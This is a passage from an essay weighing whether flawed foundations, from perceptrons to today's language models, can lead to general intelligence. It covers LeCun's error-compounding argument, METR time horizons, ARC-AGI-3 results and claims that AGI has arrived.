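The record is too selective to show that critics of poor foundations have always been wrong and will be wrong again. Neural networks are famous because they succeeded, while most of the hundred or so groups that Minsky and Papert say were experimenting with perceptrons in the 1960s are forgotten. If researchers try 20 poor foundations and each has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A famous success is therefore no evidence that poor foundations usually work, though it does refute the claim that they never can.

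Large projects built on careful foundations also did badly, but there were only a few of them, and they ran on slow computers. Cyc was a serious attempt and it fell short, but that does not show that every such attempt must fail.

Both sides also change what counts as success, and each accuses the other of doing so. In 1957 Simon treated the chess championship as a sign that machines would soon match the whole range of human thought. When a computer won in 1997, many researchers dismissed the victory as brute force. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they claim that a machine has mastered reading because it beat people on one test. The fairest evidence comes from claims written down before the result, such as Lenat's sentences, Dreyfus's table and Simon's deadlines. By that standard, several specific claims that machines could never do something have proved wrong, and so have nearly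 all the early forecasts of when they would.

A better defense of the poor-input objection is that success came only after someone improved the foundation. Much of this is true. Perceptrons needed trainable inner layers, and ImageNet needed people to vote on what its photographs showed. OpenAI filtered its main collection of web pages from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes before training GPT-3, and later models needed human feedback to become useful assistants.

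But these repairs were partial. ImageNet kept some wrong labels, and GPT-3's text still contained countless false statements. The repairs were also made in bulk, through a vote, a filter or a training method, whereas Cyc's staff corrected their foundation mostly one assertion at a time. If sentences average 20 tokens, GPT-3 learned from about 15 billion sentences. Vetting them all at the Cyc team's early rate of 10,000 assertions per person per year would have taken 1.5 million person-years.

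## Whether today's language models are too flawed a base

GPT-3's successors still start from random numbers and a huge mass of unchecked text, although their builders now add much more training afterwards. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. They answered before the results of 2026, which make it possible to test several of the critics' arguments.

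### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that writing one token at a time dooms long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off every path that leads to a correct one. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a language model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time and 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) traces the best-known version of this argument to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022. In a thread copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he says training can reduce the error rate but cannot eliminate the problem.

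The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that no later step can repair an earlier one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. A comment in *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning. Extra tokens can therefore reduce the chance of a wrong answer.

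Repair makes an enormous difference. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of its steps, but at each later step has a 20% chance of noticing the mistake and fixing it. The table shows how often it is on the right track after a given number of steps:

| Steps | No mistake can be repaired | Every mistake can be repaired | One mistake in 100 cannot be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 94% |
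| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 87% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 95% | 37% |

The last column shows the part of LeCun's argument that still holds. The few mistakes that can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file, add up, but over a much longer stretch of work.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a mistake that made the task fail, the risk per minute would have fallen from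 about 1.1% to 0.04%.

LeCun's formula is compatible with this progress, because it sets no lower limit on e. A better test of the formula is how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the risk per minute were constant, as the formula assumes, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, so GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than the formula predicts. It probably did better than predicted on long tasks, because a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the same two points, gives 24% success on tasks of about nine hours, while the formula gives 6%.

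Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the formula in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks. With a constant 1% risk of failure per minute, success would drop from 98% to 74% over that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

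These measurements are evidence against a constant error rate, but they cannot prove that models correct their mistakes. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce a similar curve even if any error caused a task to fail. The evidence for correction comes from the models' written reasoning, in which systems such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero recheck their steps and change their approach.

### Reliability

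Succeeding half the time is a low standard. A model that meets it on 27-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, even if its risk of failure per minute were constant. A reader's comment under Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes such a model as two different products. A researcher who checks every result can keep the successes and discard the rest, while a company that sends the output straight to customers cannot use the model.

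Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. In one of his early examples, a network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. It then failed to copy odd numbers, although a person would see at once that the rule was to repeat the input. Training on more varied data widens the range of familiar inputs, but users may still not know where that range ends.

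Figures from inside the AI companies support his concern. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks that involve the software for running trained models. Someone who saw only the checks on training runs would badly overestimate how well the agents do these coding tasks.

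*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with forecasts extrapolated from METR's results. One such estimate for September 2026 was that models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. But the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to score 80%.

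People also fail at these tasks, and METR's standard has favored them by averaging only the times of those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that the doubling time is robust, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates for single models can be even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

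Von Neumann's remedy for unreliable parts, redundancy, can also work for unreliable models. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct, five independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 97% of the time, and a verifier can pick it out. Without a verifier, the user has to rely on a vote, which fails if the attempts share a mistake. Marcus's objection is therefore most serious for work that is hard to check.

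### What text leaves out

LeCun also objects to text as training material. *Yann LeCun's Insights on Large Language Models and Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2026) summarizes his view that language is only a fraction of what people understand, and that they learn the rest from a continuous stream of sights, sounds and touch. In the 2024 interview, LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes over the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. A large language model of the time was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, a fiftieth as much.

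The number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much a learner can learn from it. By this calculation, an hour of staring at a blank wall would supply 72 billion bytes, but almost no structure to learn. Blind children grow up to be as intelligent as others, so a machine may not need so much visual data either. But blind children also touch and move things, which a model trained on text cannot do.

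LeCun also argues that a language model can give a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network that minimizes its average error in each pixel will predict a faint ball on both sides. He wants machines to use a "world model" to predict a more abstract summary of what will happen. In a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, covered by The Decoder, he described systems that use such a model to predict whether an action will help or hinder a goal.

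Engineers can turn continuous data into tokens, though this loses some precision. In 2023 Google DeepMind divided each movement of a robot arm into 256 steps and trained a vision and language model to output the steps as if they were words. The robot succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model that had not learned from the web. Knowledge from text and pictures therefore helped a machine act, which is evidence that such knowledge is relevant to the physical world. But the robot still failed more than a third of the time, and practice on real objects remains slow.

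LeCun was wrong about one limit of language models. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, language models were answering questions about this correctly, though that is still much easier than carrying a table down a flight of stairs. As with Lenat's sentences about the police and the demonstrators, text contained more than critics of learning from text thought.

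### Good pictures from disorganized networks

A model could also give good answers and still be poorly organized internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. "Fractured" means a network stores one idea as several unconnected pieces, such as separate procedures for counting bricks and counting apples. "Entangled" means things that should be separate interfere with each other, so changing the hair color in a generated picture also changes the trees behind it.

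Kumar and colleagues' main experiment compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the color there, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They chose the ones they liked from 15 at a time as parents for the next generation, usually without a final picture in mind. The researchers trained the second network by gradient descent to copy the finished skull, and its picture looks identical.

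The two networks were very different inside. Each artificial neuron also responds to every point, so the researchers could display its activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's activity was a patchwork that became symmetrical only in the last layer. When the researchers varied single connections, the bred network's skull opened its mouth or winked, while the trained network's skull distorted in meaningless ways.

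*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that judging a network only by its normal output would miss this difference. If large models have the same flaw, they should be clumsy with new material, because they would apply a general principle in some places and not in others. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got ten instead of nine every time it added three chickens, two ducks and four geese.

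Three trials of each question are very few, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in newer models. The skull experiment also put no pressure on the trained network to become well organized. That network was trained to copy one picture, while the bred network's ancestors had produced many different pictures, and visitors would tend to keep networks that varied in interesting ways. A large language model has to handle millions of subjects with a limited number of parameters, which puts more pressure on it to reuse what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent must produce the flaw, and they call for further study.

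Some of the apparent disorder in these models may also come from how researchers interpret them. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire re-examined a neuron in an early image network that responds to both cars and cats, and concluded that it detects a V shape found in both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's wider argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. If he is right, nobody can yet know how badly organized those models are.

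### How much people still supply

Herbert Roitblat objects that people do the difficult part of the work. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he lists 17 human contributions to a language model, including its training data, its layers, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

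The list is accurate, but counting its entries makes the machine's share look smaller than it is. Gradient descent sets billions of numbers that no person could choose, and those numbers encode nearly all of the model's abilities. A similar list for a child could credit evolution for the brain, and parents and teachers for the lessons, leaving the child only the adjustment of synapses.

Roitblat makes the more specific claim that current models can repeat insights from the web but cannot solve "insight problems" that nobody has solved before. These problems need a new way of looking at the question. In his example, two red corner squares are cut off a checkerboard, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements one by one takes very long. The insight is that each domino covers one red and one black square, so 31 dominoes cannot cover the 30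 red and 32 black squares that remain.

Within two years, AI had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture holds that in any network of points and links that cutting any one link leaves connected, some set of loops covers every link exactly twice. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an unreleased model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra, its new public model, to convert the proof into a form that a computer could check.

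More proofs followed in the autumn. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central problems in the field. That month OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came in November. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems.

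The proofs count against Roitblat's claim that models could not solve such problems at all. He would answer, correctly, that solving a problem does not show how a machine solved it. The proofs also count against the strongest fears about compounding errors and fractured knowledge. If each step of a 10,000-step proof has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof will be right about once in 22,000 attempts unless something catches the mistakes. And the models solved these problems when little or nothing had been written about how to do so, which is where Kumar and colleagues expected fractured knowledge to do the most harm.

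Mathematics nevertheless suits machines unusually well, because people had already stated the problems exactly and a program can check a proof. Roitblat's point is stronger for problems that someone first has to define, such as what to do about flooding in Venice. METR tested a similar kind of problem by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

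Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that people still contribute as systems learn more, but their contribution "relocates", mostly to places that nobody measures. Brooks said much the same about Sutton's bitter lesson. In the 1980s people wrote the rules of an expert system, and in 2026 they decide which problem a model should work on and whether its answer matters.

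### Learning new games

Chollet argues that training on enormous amounts of data can produce skill without intelligence, so he designed tests of how well a system learns something unfamiliar. His ARC-AGI puzzles show a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For years the puzzles were easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

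The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a partly private set of games under two conditions. In the standard condition, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the software also preserved Astra's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories:

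| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% belongs to the harness, the software around the model. But this harness contained no knowledge of the games. It let the model keep its earlier thinking, much as a person remembers why he made his last move. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores had tripled with the same two settings. However, ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra did not.

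The number of actions Astra took bears most directly on Chollet's definition. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its standard for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

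Astra had previous experience when it started the games, however, and Chollet's definition takes that into account. Someone who takes in 10 million words a year will have taken in 200 million by the age of 20. Llama 3, a smaller and older model than Astra, was trained on more than 50,000 times as many. A language model is an extremely inefficient learner if its pretraining is compared with a person's childhood alone. If the comparison also includes the evolution that shaped the child's brain, there is no agreed way to calculate the result.

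The games are also simple by design, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization but says it is not proof of general intelligence.

### Models that help build their successors

A flawed base might be good enough if it can help build a better one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

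METR has tried to measure the effect at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the capabilities of Anthropic's models have been advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of this acceleration. If so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones.

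Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind was more reserved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the laboratory saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory credited its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard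 to reconcile, unless the effect grew quickly or he was counting something different.

Faster research may not remove the flaws. Models are best at the parts of research that have a clear test, such as making code run faster, and weaker at choosing a research direction. If the base lacks something that no current test measures, automated researchers could spend a long time improving everything else.

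### Claims that general intelligence has arrived

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither defined AGI or offered a test for it. Both companies also profit from enthusiasm about AI, which is a reason to rely on the evidence rather than their confidence.

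The AGI Society, an organization of researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with the tests proposed since Turing and found that none of those tests is generally accepted. Astra's scores are also uneven. They were near perfect in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, but 72.6% on a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a different model.

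Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set a standard in advance. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks included writing legal briefs without invented cases and more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Marcus cited the list in his answer to Huang. Such a list prevents either side from changing the standard afterwards, though it cannot settle what the word means.

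If general intelligence means performing well across many tasks and learning unfamiliar ones, Astra has a good deal of both abilities. How much is enough is a matter of judgment, and Astra's weak scores on long practical tasks are a fair reason to require more.

### Does this base lead there?

Someone can deny that general intelligence has arrived and still expect the present approach to reach it. Results since March 2025 support that expectation more than the AAAI's respondents did. Systems built on models pretrained on text now do several things critics had said they could not, and where they fail has kept changing as their builders added training and computation.

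The gains are uneven, which is a reason to keep the first-step fallacy in mind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If nobody can check the answers to the remaining problems, the recent pace may be a poor guide to progress on them. But models have also improved at designing evaluations, a task with no automatic test, and they have learned to play games they had never seen.

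No one has yet proved that today's language models can or cannot lead to general intelligence. We have the best chance of finding out when critics name a task they expect text-based systems to fail at, as LeCun did with his table example.

### Still "just" language models?

The survey covered "current approaches", which have since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on alignment (making it do what people intend). The model also writes and runs its own tools when the software around it allows this. In one maze game, it wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would go.

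Predicting text was not enough, since OpenAI had to add so much to it, but the additions work only because pretraining came first. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 falls from 99.9% to 62.7% without the preserved reasoning. Reinforcement learning on text would almost never find a correct answer to reward if the model had not been pretrained.
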